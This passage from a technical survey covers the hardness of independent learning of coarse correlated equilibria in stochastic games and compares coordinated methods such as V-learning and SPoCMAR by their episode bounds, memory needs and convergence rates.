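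The proof turns a logical formula into a set of decision processes. The formula is a list of clauses, each with three literals (variables or their negations), at least one of which must be true. Each variable becomes a state in which the player picks true or false. Each clause becomes a process that starts at the clause's first literal. If the player's choice makes that literal true, the player earns 1 and the episode is effectively over. Otherwise the player moves to the next literal, and earns nothing if all three fail. A policy therefore acts as a truth assignment and earns 1 on exactly the clauses it satisfies. If the adversary draws clauses at random, a low-regret learner soon earns almost as much as the best assignment, which reveals whether some assignment satisfies every clause.

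Brown's version of this proof has a gap, because a policy that depends on the step can make a variable true at step 1 and false at step 2. Brown includes every clause in all six orders to prevent this, but that isn't enough. If each clause contains either only plain variables or only negated ones, a policy that picks true at step 1 and false at step 2 satisfies every clause in every order, even if no single assignment satisfies them all. The proof is easily repaired by giving each variable a separate copy for each of the three steps, so that each state appears at only one step, and adding clauses that force the copies to agree.

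Players therefore cannot copy the method that works in one-shot games, where each player uses a rule that guarantees low regret against any opponents. Any efficient algorithm that leads all players to a CCE must have high regret against some opponents.

### When everyone runs the same algorithm

This hardness result assumes adversarial opponents, so it need not apply when the other players are also learning. All players could run the same algorithm, designed to keep the environment predictable for one another. In one-shot games, this kind of cooperation reduces total regret from order $\sqrt T$ to a constant.

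Brown gives such an algorithm for stochastic games, called Parallel Local Learning. The players learn in every state at once and fix their estimate of a state's value after enough visits. Whenever estimates for later steps change, the players discard their estimates for earlier steps and start again. This can take up to $(S+1)^H+1$ rounds of learning, each with many episodes. With 10 states and 10 steps, that is about $2.6\times10^{10}$ rounds. The result is a correlated equilibrium, but the players do not have low regret while they learn, and they need shared random numbers to play the equilibrium afterwards.

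Foster and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions about PPAD, that no efficient algorithm run independently by all players gives each of them vanishing average regret if deviating players may use their memory of the episode.

### Sparse CCEs

Independent learners share no random numbers, so they play a product policy in every episode. If every learner has low regret over $T$ episodes, choosing uniformly at random from the $T$ product policies they played gives an approximate CCE. Foster and colleagues therefore set learning aside and study SparseCCE, the problem of finding $T$ product policies whose uniform mixture is an ε-CCE, given a full description of the game.

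Any efficient learning algorithm that meets the goal would solve this problem. The problem can also be attempted by a central computer that knows all the rewards and transitions and controls every player. If even that computer cannot find the list efficiently, independent learners cannot either.

A solution always exists, even with $T=1$, because any Nash equilibrium qualifies. In a one-shot game, Hedge finds a solution of modest length, but backward induction does not produce a short list. In an earlier example, it mixed 11,513 product distributions at every state and step and drew from each mixture separately. With 10 states and 10 steps, a list covering every combination would contain $11{,}513^{100}$, or about $10^{406}$, policies.

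### From a short list to a Nash equilibrium

The proof for two players starts from an arbitrary one-shot game with payoffs between 0 and 1. In the stochastic game, the players play it $K$ times, always from the same state, and receive their average payoff. After each round, the game passes through a state that shows the two actions and then returns. Players using Markov policies cannot react to earlier rounds, because the game has left that state before the next round begins, but a deviator with memory can use everything they have seen.

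Suppose a list of $T$ product Markov policies forms an ε-CCE. The deviator knows the list but not which policy the common seed selected, so they start by giving each policy a weight of $1/T$. After every round they apply Bayes' rule, multiplying each weight by the probability that policy gave to the opponent's action, and then play a best response to the resulting forecast.

Let $y_k$ be the opponent's actual mixed strategy in round $k$ and $q_k$ the deviator's forecast. Since the selected policy began with weight $1/T$, the forecasts satisfy

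$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(y_k\,\|\,q_k)\big]\;\le\;\ln T,$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a forecast is from the truth. The total error depends only on the length of the list, so with enough rounds the average error becomes small. Pinsker's inequality then implies that the deviator's average payoff is within $\sqrt{2\ln T/K}$ of what they would get by responding optimally to $y_k$ in every round.

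In an ε-CCE this deviation gains at most ε. A player's average gain from an optimal response, taken over all policies and rounds, is therefore at most $\varepsilon+\sqrt{2\ln T/K}$. The same holds for the other player. For at least one policy and round, the two players' gains together are then at most

$$2\varepsilon+2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{K}},$$

so their strategies in that round form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game. An algorithm can find it by checking all $TK$ combinations.

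For instance, suppose the list contains a million policies and ε is 0.05. With 11,053 rounds, some policy in the list is a 0.2-approximate Nash equilibrium. With twice as many rounds, the same holds for a list of $10^{12}$ policies. The list must therefore grow exponentially with the number of rounds for the seed to stay useful against a deviator who can work it out. Backward induction avoids this by using a new seed at every step.

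Foster and colleagues measure the size $n$ of a two-player game by the largest of its number of states, number of actions per player, horizon and bits per number. An algorithm that solves the problem for lists shorter than $\exp(\varepsilon^2\sqrt n/32)$ would, with only polynomial extra time, find $4\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibria of every two-player game with $\sqrt n$ actions.

Therefore, for any constant $C$ above 4, no polynomial-time algorithm always finds a list of at most $n^C$ product Markov policies with an error of at most $n^{-1/C}$, unless PPAD equals P (the class of problems solvable in polynomial time). With $C=5$ and $n=100{,}000$, the limits are $10^{25}$ policies and an error of 0.1. The result is about how running time grows with $n$, so it does not prove that any particular game of this size is hard.

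### Players with memory

The two-player theorem restricts the learners to Markov policies. If their policies can depend on history, they can threaten each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players can cooperate because each would punish a defection. Their behaviour in a single round then need not resemble a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, so the theorem's proof fails.

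Foster and colleagues get around this by adding a third player and using a technique from work on repeated games. In each round, the third player picks one of the other two and suggests a different action for them. The third player receives the amount by which the suggestion would have raised the chosen player's payoff in the original game, and the chosen player loses that amount. The remaining player's payoff is zero.

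An original player can avoid significant losses by forecasting the others' actions and responding optimally, because no suggestion can then improve much on their action. Threats don't affect this guarantee. Since the payoffs sum to zero, the third player must earn close to nothing in an approximate CCE. But whenever the two original players are far from a Nash equilibrium, the third player could earn something by suggesting a profitable switch. So if the third player does this, the original players must be close to a Nash equilibrium in most rounds. An algorithm can simulate such play and search the rounds for an approximate Nash equilibrium.

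The simulation uses random numbers, so the three-player theorem assumes that PPAD-hard problems have no efficient randomised algorithm, which is slightly stronger than assuming that PPAD differs from P. The theorem covers all product policies, with or without memory. Neither theorem covers players who share random numbers, but V-learning uses shared randomness only after learning has finished, so both theorems apply to the policies it plays during learning.

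### When nobody knows the game

The third main result of Foster and colleagues concerns an algorithm that doesn't know the game and has to learn about it by choosing policies, running an episode and observing what happens. With $m$ players, finding a list of product policies with low regret takes at least $2^{cm}$ episodes, for some constant $c>0$. This holds even for a central algorithm with unlimited computing power, so the result needs no assumption about computation.

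The proof relies on a similar bound for Nash equilibria. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, showed that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of a game with $m$ players can require $2^{\Omega(m)}$ queries about payoffs. Finding a CCE of a one-shot game takes only a polynomial number of queries in $m$. With two or three players, the difficulty is computational, because the players can estimate every reward and transition probability from a polynomial number of episodes. With many players, the amount of data needed is also an obstacle.

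### Deviators without memory

These proofs rely on a deviator who works out the seed during the episode. A deviator who must commit to a Markov policy cannot do this, so a weaker guarantee may still be possible. According to Foster and colleagues, *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games* (Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2023) achieves such a guarantee. If all players run its algorithm independently, each has vanishing regret against every fixed Markov policy.

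Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar describe the result more narrowly in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (September 2026), as applying when players affect one another's costs but not one another's transitions. They say it is still open whether an efficient independent algorithm exists for Markov deviations in general. In both accounts, the guarantee does not cover deviators with memory, like the one who gained 1/4 in the earlier two-step example.

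### Slower learning at earlier steps

Yorulmaz and colleagues cover deviators with memory by accepting a much higher cost. Their algorithm needs no communication or shared randomness and works for every finite-horizon game. In each state and at each step, a player runs a relative of Optimistic Hedge that uses the values from the last episode as a forecast for the next one. The players learn at different speeds at different steps. The learning rate at step $h$ is

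$$\eta_h=\eta_0\,T^{-\alpha_h},\qquad \alpha_h=\frac{3(H-h)+1}{3H+1},$$

so they learn slowest at the first step and fastest at the last.

This keeps the unknown weights $d_h^t(s)$ nearly constant. The chance of reaching a state at step $h$ depends only on what the players do before step $h$. If their behaviour at earlier steps changes slowly, each state at step $h$ presents a learning problem with almost fixed weights, which the players can solve before the weights shift much. Leaving out constants and factors that depend on the size of the game, the regret from step $h$ is at most

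$$\frac{1}{\eta_h}+\frac{T\sum_{\ell<h}\eta_\ell}{\eta_h}+T\,\eta_h\,\eta_H^2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary regret from learning, the second comes from drift in the weights, and the third comes from errors in the forecasts. To keep each term below $\varepsilon T$, the last step needs a learning rate of about $\varepsilon^{1/3}$, and each earlier step needs a rate $\varepsilon$ times that of the next step. The first step therefore has a rate of about $\varepsilon^{H-2/3}$, and its regret from learning stays below $\varepsilon T$ only if $T$ is at least about $\varepsilon^{-(H+1/3)}$. Equivalently, the error after $T$ episodes is of order $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$.

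For ε = 0.1, with all constants set to one, the players need $10^{16/3}$, or about $2\times10^5$, episodes at $H=5$ and $10^{31/3}$, or about $2\times10^{10}$, at $H=10$. Each additional step multiplies the number of episodes by ten. At $H=5$, the learning rate falls from 0.46 at the last step to 0.000046 at the first.

The constants in the bound make the guarantee far weaker. For two players with two actions each, $H=5$ and total costs between 0 and 5, the bound requires about $4\times10^{24}$ episodes at ε = 0.1, even with the best choice of $\eta_0$. The algorithm may need far fewer in practice. Yorulmaz and colleagues ran it for 1,000 episodes on four small games, including a routing game and a three-player public-goods game, and the CCE gap fell in all of them. Tests on such small games provide little evidence about how the number of episodes needed grows with the horizon.

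In these calculations, every player learns the exact value of each action after every episode. In a second version, players use only what they observe while playing. They keep their policies fixed for a block of episodes, estimate the values and then update their policies. They also try every action with some minimum probability. This version takes longer by a polynomial factor, and it requires that players exploring in this way always reach every state with at least some fixed probability.

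### Why discounting lowers the cost

As with backward induction, the players can cut a discounted game off early. To keep the neglected part below $\varepsilon/2$, they need only the first

$$L=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\!\big(2/((1-\gamma)\varepsilon)\big)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}\right\rceil$$

steps. For a fixed discount factor, $L$ grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Since the number of episodes is roughly $1/\varepsilon$ to the power $L$, it grows like

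$$(1/\varepsilon)^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}.$$

Computer scientists call such growth quasi-polynomial. It eventually exceeds every polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ but stays well below exponential growth.

The number of episodes still depends heavily on the discount factor. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the players need to consider 6 steps, and the formula with constants set to one gives about $2\times10^8$ episodes. With the same ε and γ = 0.9, they need to consider 51 steps, and the formula gives about $6\times10^{66}$ episodes.

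Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound. For every fixed discount factor and every polynomial limit on the length of the list, no polynomial-time algorithm always finds a sparse CCE whose error is a sufficiently high inverse power of the game's size. The proof embeds the repeated game of Foster and colleagues in a discounted game. Rewards at step $h$ are multiplied by $\gamma^{h-1}$, so the repeated game can have only about $\log n$ rounds if the error is to remain an inverse power of the size.

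With so few rounds and a list of polynomial length, the deviator's forecasts still have constant average error, so the reduction finds only approximate Nash equilibria with constant error. This problem is unlikely to be PPAD-hard, because Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's algorithm solves it in time $n^{O(\log n)}$ for two players with $n$ actions each. The proof therefore needs a stronger assumption, the "ETH for PPAD", to rule out a polynomial-time algorithm.

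### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

The original Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a formula with three literals per clause, takes at least $2^{cn}$ time for some constant $c>0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm takes

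$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

time, up to a polynomial factor. It works for any fixed number of literals per clause.

ETH for PPAD is a similar assumption about End-of-the-Line, the model problem of PPAD. *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, 2015) defines $n$ as the number of input bits to the circuits, which may have $n$ gates, up to logarithmic factors. Rubinstein instead defines $n$ as the size of the circuits' description. Both papers assume that solving the problem takes time $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$, where the tilde allows the exponent to be smaller than $n$ by a factor of any fixed power of $\log n$.

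Both papers predate the refutation, so we have to infer its effect from these definitions. An End-of-the-Line instance translates into a 3-SAT formula with one variable for each input bit and gate and a few clauses per gate, so the number of variables is proportional to the number of gates. The new algorithm therefore solves an instance with $n$ gates in time $2^{o(n)}$, where the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. This refutes any version of ETH for PPAD that assumes $2^{\Omega(n)}$ time, without the tilde, for circuits with $n$ gates.

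The algorithm does not contradict the versions with a tilde, because the tilde already allows for much larger savings. The algorithm lowers the exponent by a factor of about $\sqrt{\log n}/\log\log n$, which is roughly 1.4 for a million variables if one ignores constants.

| Assumed time for End-of-the-Line | Meaning of $n$ | After the refutation (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{\Omega(n)}$ | Number of gates | False |
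| $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$ | Size of the circuits (Rubinstein) | Not contradicted |
| $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$ | Input bits, with about $n$ gates up to logarithmic factors (Babichenko and colleagues) | Not contradicted |
| More than any polynomial (PPAD differs from P) | Length of the input | Not contradicted |

Yorulmaz and colleagues write their assumption as $2^{\Omega(\tilde n)}$ for instances of size $\tilde n$, with the tilde on the $n$ instead of the Ω. Taken literally, this is false if size means the number of gates, or the number of bits in a description that lists every wire by number. In the second case, naming a wire takes about $\log n$ bits, so the circuits have so few input bits that trying every input takes only $2^{O(\tilde n/\log \tilde n)}$ steps. But the lower bound uses the assumption only through a theorem of Rubinstein's, which needs only the version with the tilde on the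 Ω, so the bound still holds under the assumption as Rubinstein states it.

By that theorem, finding a Nash equilibrium with some constant error in two-player games with $n$ actions per player takes time $n^{(\log n)^{1-o(1)}}$. Foster and colleagues also use the theorem to extend their two-player result to a constant error and to lists of quasi-polynomial length, so the extension still holds too. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* and *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation*, both from October 2026, also write the bound with a tilde on the Ω.

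An even weaker assumption might be enough. Babichenko and colleagues use a related circuit problem to build two-player games with about $N=2^{\sqrt n}$ actions. If that problem takes $2^{n^\alpha}$ time, finding an approximate Nash equilibrium takes about

$$2^{(\log N)^{2\alpha}}=N^{(\log N)^{2\alpha-1}}$$

time, which exceeds every polynomial in $N$ whenever α is above 1/2. To undermine this argument, an algorithm would have to reduce the exponent from about $n$ to about $\sqrt n$, far more than the new 3-SAT algorithm does.

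The refutation still weakens the case for ETH for PPAD. Babichenko and colleagues proposed it by analogy with ETH, and that analogy no longer supports it. The other main evidence is the lower bounds for algorithms that use the circuits only as black boxes. Those bounds still hold, but they don't apply to algorithms that examine the circuits' gates, such as one that translates the circuits into a formula.

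The refutation does not affect the results that assume only that PPAD differs from P, which include the hardness of stationary CCEs and the two-player theorem on sparse CCEs. Nor does it affect the three-player theorem, which makes a slightly stronger assumption about randomised algorithms, or the bound on the number of episodes, which needs no such assumption. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also announced a proof of the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture, though the paper still treats the conjecture as an assumption. With that proof, the hardness of non-perfect stationary CCEs at a constant error would also follow from PPAD differing from P alone.

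## Learning with coordination: polynomial guarantees and their price

Players who share random numbers can efficiently learn a CCE of any finite-horizon stochastic game, which independent learners probably cannot do. They don't need to know the rewards or transition probabilities in advance, and the number of episodes required grows only polynomially with the size of the game. That number can still be enormous, and some learning methods produce a plan that players can follow only by consulting a record of what they did while learning.

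### The curse of many players

The obvious way to learn an unknown game, estimating its rewards and transitions and then running backward induction on the estimates, needs too many episodes when there are many players. Ten players with ten actions each have $10^{10}$ joint actions in every state. With 100 states and 10 steps, there are $10^{13}$ combinations of joint action, state and step. Each episode shows only ten of them, so seeing every combination once takes at least $10^{12}$ episodes, and a usable estimate needs many more.

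Qinghua Liu and colleagues analysed a central method of this kind in 2021. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, give its cost as

$$\frac{H^4S^2\prod_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, up to constants and logarithms, where $A_i$ is the number of actions of player $i$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at every step, so an error of ε = 0.1 over ten steps is 1% of the largest possible total. In the example, the formula gives $10^{20}$ episodes, and each additional player multiplies this by ten.

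A player deciding whether to opt out of a plan needs much less information. They only need to know what each of their own ten actions would earn against the others' play. Hedge uses this fact in one-shot games, and V-learning does the same in games with states.

### One update of V-learning

Three groups developed versions of V-learning at about the same time: Jin, Liu and colleagues; Song, Mei and Bai (2021), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*; and Mao and Başar. For each state $s$ and step $h$, each player keeps an estimated value $V_h(s)$, a count of visits, and a separate bandit algorithm that chooses actions. A bandit algorithm is a no-regret rule for players who see only the payoff of the action they took. Its regret typically grows with $\sqrt A$, compared with $\sqrt{\log A}$ for Hedge, because it has to try an action to learn its payoff.

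Suppose a player visits state $s$ at step $h$ for the $t$-th time, receives reward $r$ and moves to state $s'$. The player then updates a running estimate:

$$\tilde V_h(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,\tilde V_h(s)+\alpha_t\big[r+V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_t\big],\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{H+1}{H+t}.$$

The value $V_h(s)$ is this estimate, capped at $H+1-h$, the most a player can earn from step $h$ on. The player also passes a loss of $(H-r-V_{h+1}(s'))/H$ to the bandit algorithm for that state and step, and the algorithm adjusts its action probabilities.

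A player with ten actions visits a state for the 9,990th time, at step 4 of 10, so the new observation has weight $\alpha_t=0.0011$. If the old estimate is 6, the reward is 0.5, the value of the next state is 3.5 and the bonus $\beta_t$ is about 1, the player moves the estimate towards the sum of the last three, about 5, which lowers it to 5.9989. The loss is 0.6.

The bonus makes unfamiliar states look attractive, so the players explore them. It is of order $\sqrt{H^3A/t}$. With constants and logarithms set to one, this gives the value of 1 above, and the bonus exceeds 7, the cap at step 4, on each of the first 204 visits. The estimate therefore stays at the cap for at least that long.

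None of this requires players to see the others' actions or even know that other players exist. Each player stores 1,000 state values, whereas a table of values for joint actions would have $10^{13}$ entries.

### Replaying past episodes

Separate learning in every state failed in the earlier example with left and right turns, because a deviator could time their visits to a state. V-learning avoids this problem by building its final plan differently from the average play of no-regret learners. After $K$ episodes of learning, the players follow the plan like this:

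1. A shared random seed picks one of the $K$ episodes, say episode $k$.
2. At each step, the players look up their visits to the current state at that step before episode $k$. The seed picks one of these visits.
3. Each player draws an action from the policy they had at that visit. The episode of that visit becomes the new $k$ for the next step.

For instance, the players might use the seed to draw episode 600,000. If they had visited the current state 40,000 times by then, they might draw the 38,000th of those visits, which took place in episode 571,204. At the next step, they consider only visits before episode 571,204. All players see the same states and use the same seed, so they always draw the same episode without communicating.

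The seed picks each visit with probability equal to its weight in the value estimate. Each update to that estimate used the next state's value at the time. By continuing from the same episode, the players follow the policies that produced this next value. $V_h(s)$ is therefore the true value of the plan, apart from noise and bonuses. Since the bandit algorithm has low regret under the same weights, no player gains much by committing to another action in that state. This holds for every $k$, so working out which episode the players have just replayed doesn't help a deviator. The errors add up over the steps, as in backward induction.

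The weights strongly favour recent visits. With $H=10$, the latest tenth of the visits carries about 69% of the weight. If visits occur evenly over time, each step reduces the episode number by a twelfth on average, so after ten steps the players are using policies from about 42% of the way to the first episode drawn. With equal weights, each step would halve the episode number on average, and ten steps would take the players back to about a thousandth of the way.

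### How many episodes V-learning needs

V-learning finds an ε-CCE within

$$\frac{H^5SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, up to constants and logarithms, where $A$ is now the largest number of actions of any player. The number of players appears only inside a logarithm. Song and colleagues prove the same bound. Mao (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Nonzero-Sum Markov Games*, reports $H^6$ for the first version by Mao and Başar and $H^5$ for a later one. The later version works in stages, which removes the need for a bandit algorithm with low weighted regret. *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents this version, which also begins its plan by drawing a past episode at random.

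Any method needs at least order $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, so V-learning's bound is within a factor of $H^2$ of the best possible. Jin, Liu and colleagues attribute one factor of $H$ to the way V-learning weights its observations. They think a finer regret analysis might remove the other.

The same method learns a correlated equilibrium if the players use bandit algorithms with low swap regret. Swap regret measures how much a player would have gained by consistently replacing each action with another, for example by playing action 3 whenever they played action 1. A standard construction by Blum and Mansour runs one copy of a no-regret rule for each action. Copy $a$ gives the probabilities of playing each action in place of $a$, and the player chooses action probabilities that stay the same after all these replacements. The number of episodes needed rises to $H^5SA^2/\varepsilon^2$ in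 the analysis of Jin, Liu and colleagues, and to $H^6SA^2/\varepsilon^2$ in that of Song and colleagues.

### SPoCMAR: a plan that ignores history

V-learning's plan depends on history because the episode drawn at one step limits the choice at the next. Until 2022, methods for learning a Markov CCE needed a number of episodes that grew exponentially with the number of players. Daskalakis and colleagues designed SPoCMAR to avoid this growth.

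Backward induction starts from the last step, but in an unknown game the players must first find their way to the states that occur there. SPoCMAR therefore keeps a policy cover, a collection of joint policies that lead to the states found so far. A state may be easy to reach at one step and hard to reach at another, so the cover treats each pair of a state and a step separately. Learning proceeds in stages:

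1. The players work backwards from the last step. To learn about step $h$, they follow each policy in the cover for the first $h-1$ steps and then let new bandit algorithms choose their actions. They also do this with a policy that picks every action at random.
2. They record the joint actions taken in each state at step $h$. The plan for that state is to pick one of the recorded joint actions at random. Its value is the average of the reward plus the value of the next state. States that the cover doesn't yet reach at that step get the highest possible value.
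3. After completing the plan for all steps, the players follow it for a further set of episodes and count how often they reach each state. If they often reach a state at a step that the cover lacks, they add the plan to the cover and start another stage. Otherwise they stop and keep the plan.

While the players learn about step $h$, the values for step $h+1$ stay fixed. Each state is then a one-shot game with fixed payoffs, and the recorded joint actions form an approximate CCE of that game. Every stage but the last adds a pair to the cover, so there are at most $SH$ stages.

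The stopping rule also protects against players who deviate to reach unexplored states. The plan is an approximate CCE of an imaginary game in which those states give the maximum reward, so a deviation yields at least as much there as in the real game. Players who follow the plan rarely reach the unexplored states, so their rewards are nearly the same in both games. A deviation that was very profitable in the real game would therefore gain more in the imaginary game than an approximate CCE allows.

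The guarantee holds only on average over the starting state. Backward induction on a known game gives a perfect CCE, but no learner can guarantee good play in states that the players cannot reach often enough to learn about.

SPoCMAR needs at most order

$$\frac{H^{10}S^3A}{\varepsilon^3}$$

episodes. The calculation behind this bound starts with about $H^6A/\varepsilon^2$ visits to each state at each step. The cover may reach some states with a probability of only about $\varepsilon/(SH^2)$, so one policy in the cover may have to run for $H^8SA/\varepsilon^3$ episodes to collect them. There are up to $S$ such policies for each step, $H$ steps in a stage and $SH$ stages, which gives the remaining factor of $S^2H^2$.

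In a discounted game, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the effective horizon ten times as long, which multiplies the bound by $10^{10}$.

### Polynomial and practicable

With $H=10$, $S=100$, $A=10$ and ε = 0.1, the two formulas give

$$\text{SPoCMAR: }\;10^{10}\times10^{6}\times10\times10^{3}=10^{20},\qquad \text{V-learning: }\;10^{5}\times10^{2}\times10\times10^{2}=10^{10}.$$

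At a million simulated episodes per second, V-learning's bound of $10^{10}$ episodes would take about 2.8 hours, and SPoCMAR's bound of $10^{20}$ would take about 3.2 million years. Both bounds are polynomial, but only V-learning's is practical for this game. The central method's bound is exponential in the number of players. It equals SPoCMAR's with ten players and is lower with nine or fewer.

The omitted factors make both figures larger. The logarithm in V-learning's bound raises its figure to about $4\times10^{11}$ if we allow a 10% chance of failure, which would take nearly five days. Daskalakis and colleagues specify most of SPoCMAR's settings, and these imply a limit of more than $10^{24}$ episodes. Even the lower bound, $10^8$ episodes for a game of this size, would take players without a simulator 83 million years if each step took a month.

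An upper bound gives a number of episodes that is enough, but far fewer may be needed. In 2023 two papers lowered the bound for learning a Markov CCE to $H^6S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, or $10^{13}$ in the example. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) runs a bandit algorithm in every state and gives each state a bonus that shrinks as the expected number of visits grows, whereas SPoCMAR treats states as either familiar or unknown. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (2023) reaches the same bound with a policy cover. It also gives the first efficient method for learning a Markov correlated equilibrium, with a bound larger by a factor of $A$. At least a factor of $10^7$ in SPoCMAR's figure of $10^{20}$ therefore came from the algorithm and its analysis rather than from the difficulty of the game.

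| Method | Form of the plan | Episodes for an ε-CCE | In the example with ten players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimation (2021) | Markov | $H^4S^2\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{20}$ |
| V-learning | History-dependent | $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{10}$ |
| SPoCMAR | Markov | $H^{10}S^3A/\varepsilon^3$ | $10^{20}$ |
| The two 2023 methods | Markov | $H^6S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{13}$ |
| Lower limit for any method | Any | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^8$ |

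*Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024) still listed the 2023 bound as the best known for a Markov CCE in games with a small, finite set of states. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) again obtains V-learning's fifth-power dependence on the horizon, this time for games in which a player's reward depends on the others only through an aggregate of their actions, and suggests that a sharper analysis might lower the power. Chen and colleagues note that even for a single decision-maker, exact answers about how much data learning requires exist only in fairly basic settings.

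### What the players have to store

V-learning needs fewer episodes, but its plan takes more memory to follow. Each player must store its past policies and a record of when each state was visited. Jin, Liu and colleagues put the total at $HSK\sum_iA_i$ numbers. In the example with ten players and $K=10^{10}$ episodes, this is $10^{15}$ numbers, or 8 petabytes at eight bytes each. A player changes only one state's policy at each step, so the players can store just the changes, which take $10^{13}$ numbers, or 80 terabytes.

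With ten players, a table of the probability of every joint action at each state and step would also have $10^{13}$ entries, so the record saves no space over it. With twenty players, the record roughly doubles in size, while the table grows to $10^{23}$ entries.

SPoCMAR's plan is Markov, so players need to know only the state and the step to follow it. In its original form, the plan consists of all the joint actions recorded in the final stage, which could number more than $10^{19}$ in the example with the paper's settings. The players could instead keep a random sample of these for each state and step. By the argument of Babichenko, Barman and Peretz for one-shot games, about nine million joint actions per sample should be enough. This sampling doesn't work directly for V-learning, because the right mixture in a state depends on which episode the players replayed at the previous step.

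V-learning can produce a compact Markov plan in two-player zero-sum games. All Nash equilibria of such a game have the same value, so the players can use estimates that only decrease towards that value. Each player then averages their past policies in each state, and the two can play these averages without a shared seed. At the end of learning, they still have to exchange some information about when their estimates last changed. In general games, equilibria can have different values, so the estimates have no single target.

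### What the shared randomness does

In V-learning, the players need no shared randomness while they learn, but they need a new shared seed each time they follow the learned policy. SPoCMAR's players also need shared randomness during learning, because the policies in its cover are correlated. To follow one of these earlier policies, all players must pick the same entry from their records at each step.

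Daskalakis and colleagues estimate that SPoCMAR's learning phase takes about $H^7S^3A/\varepsilon^3$ shared random bits. The exponent of $H$ seems to be a slip, since their parameter settings give $H^{11}S^3A/\varepsilon^3$, or $10^{21}$ bits in the example, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In practice the players could agree on one short seed and expand it with the same pseudorandom generator, so the number of bits matters less than having a common source of randomness.

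But a public seed makes the plan less credible, because it reveals which episode the players are replaying. Given the episode, the players randomise independently, and a player who also knew the others' policies from that episode could best-respond to them. Neither a CCE nor a CE rules this out, because neither covers deviators who know the seed. A mediator could prevent this by keeping the seed secret and sending each player their action privately, but the players would then depend on a central coordinator at every step.

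### Faster rates with exact values

V-learning and SPoCMAR need many of their samples to explore and to average out noisy observations. Neither is necessary in the full-information setting, because after each round of learning every player learns exactly what each of their actions would earn on average in every state, given the others' current policies. The remaining question is how quickly the error falls with the number of rounds $T$.

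Before 2024, the best convergence rates were of order $T^{-3/4}$ for a CCE and $T^{-1/4}$ for a CE, up to logarithmic factors. *Õ(T⁻¹) Convergence to (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria in Full-Information General-Sum Markov Games* (Mao, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) improved both to $1/T$, again up to logarithmic factors. Cai and colleagues independently reached a similar rate for a CE with a method that stores only state values, which makes it easier to run without a central computer.

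The proof is simpler for correlated equilibria (CE) than for coarse correlated equilibria, although CE is the stricter concept. Unlike ordinary regret, swap regret is never negative, because a player can always choose to swap nothing. A bound on the sum of all players' swap regrets therefore also bounds each player's swap regret, as a CE requires.

For CCE, Mao and colleagues divided the rounds into long stages and updated the state values only between stages. Within a stage, each state is a fixed one-shot game, so they could use the 2021 analysis of Optimistic Hedge. The error is of order $\log^5T/T$. With constants set to one, this falls below $1/\sqrt T$ only after about $3.4\times10^{15}$ rounds.

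Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, reduced the error to order $\log T/T$ by adapting the cautious learning rule of Soleymani and colleagues and updating the state values in every round. With constants set to one, reaching an error of 0.001 takes about 9,100 rounds at this rate and more than five billion at the earlier one. The bound also grows more slowly with the number of actions $A$ for a CCE than for a CE, as $(\log A)^2$ rather than $A^{2.5}$. With 100 actions, these factors are about 21 and 100,000.

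These rates leave out the computation needed to find each action's exact average reward and transition probabilities, which Yorulmaz and Başar assume players can get from an oracle. The number of rounds does not grow exponentially with the number of players, but this computation may, unless the game has a helpful structure or the players accept estimates from samples.

### Why the hardness of independent learning still stands

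The independent learners in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* also see exact values, but they need about $2\times10^{10}$ rounds for ten steps and ε = 0.1, with all other factors set to one. At a rate of $\log T/T$, 36 rounds would suffice.

Finding a short list of product policies that forms a CCE is PPAD-hard even when the whole game is known, so full information does not explain the difference. Like V-learning, the fast methods use the shared seed to draw a new round from the record at every step, and they don't produce such a list. With 36 rounds and ten steps, there are up to $36^{10}$, or about $3.7\times10^{15}$, sequences of rounds, and this number grows exponentially with the horizon. A deviator who works out one draw therefore learns little about the next.

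The hardness results concern the policies that players use while they learn, whereas V-learning's equilibrium guarantee covers only the plan they construct afterwards.

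## Assumptions that shrink the game: linear features, crowds and special structure

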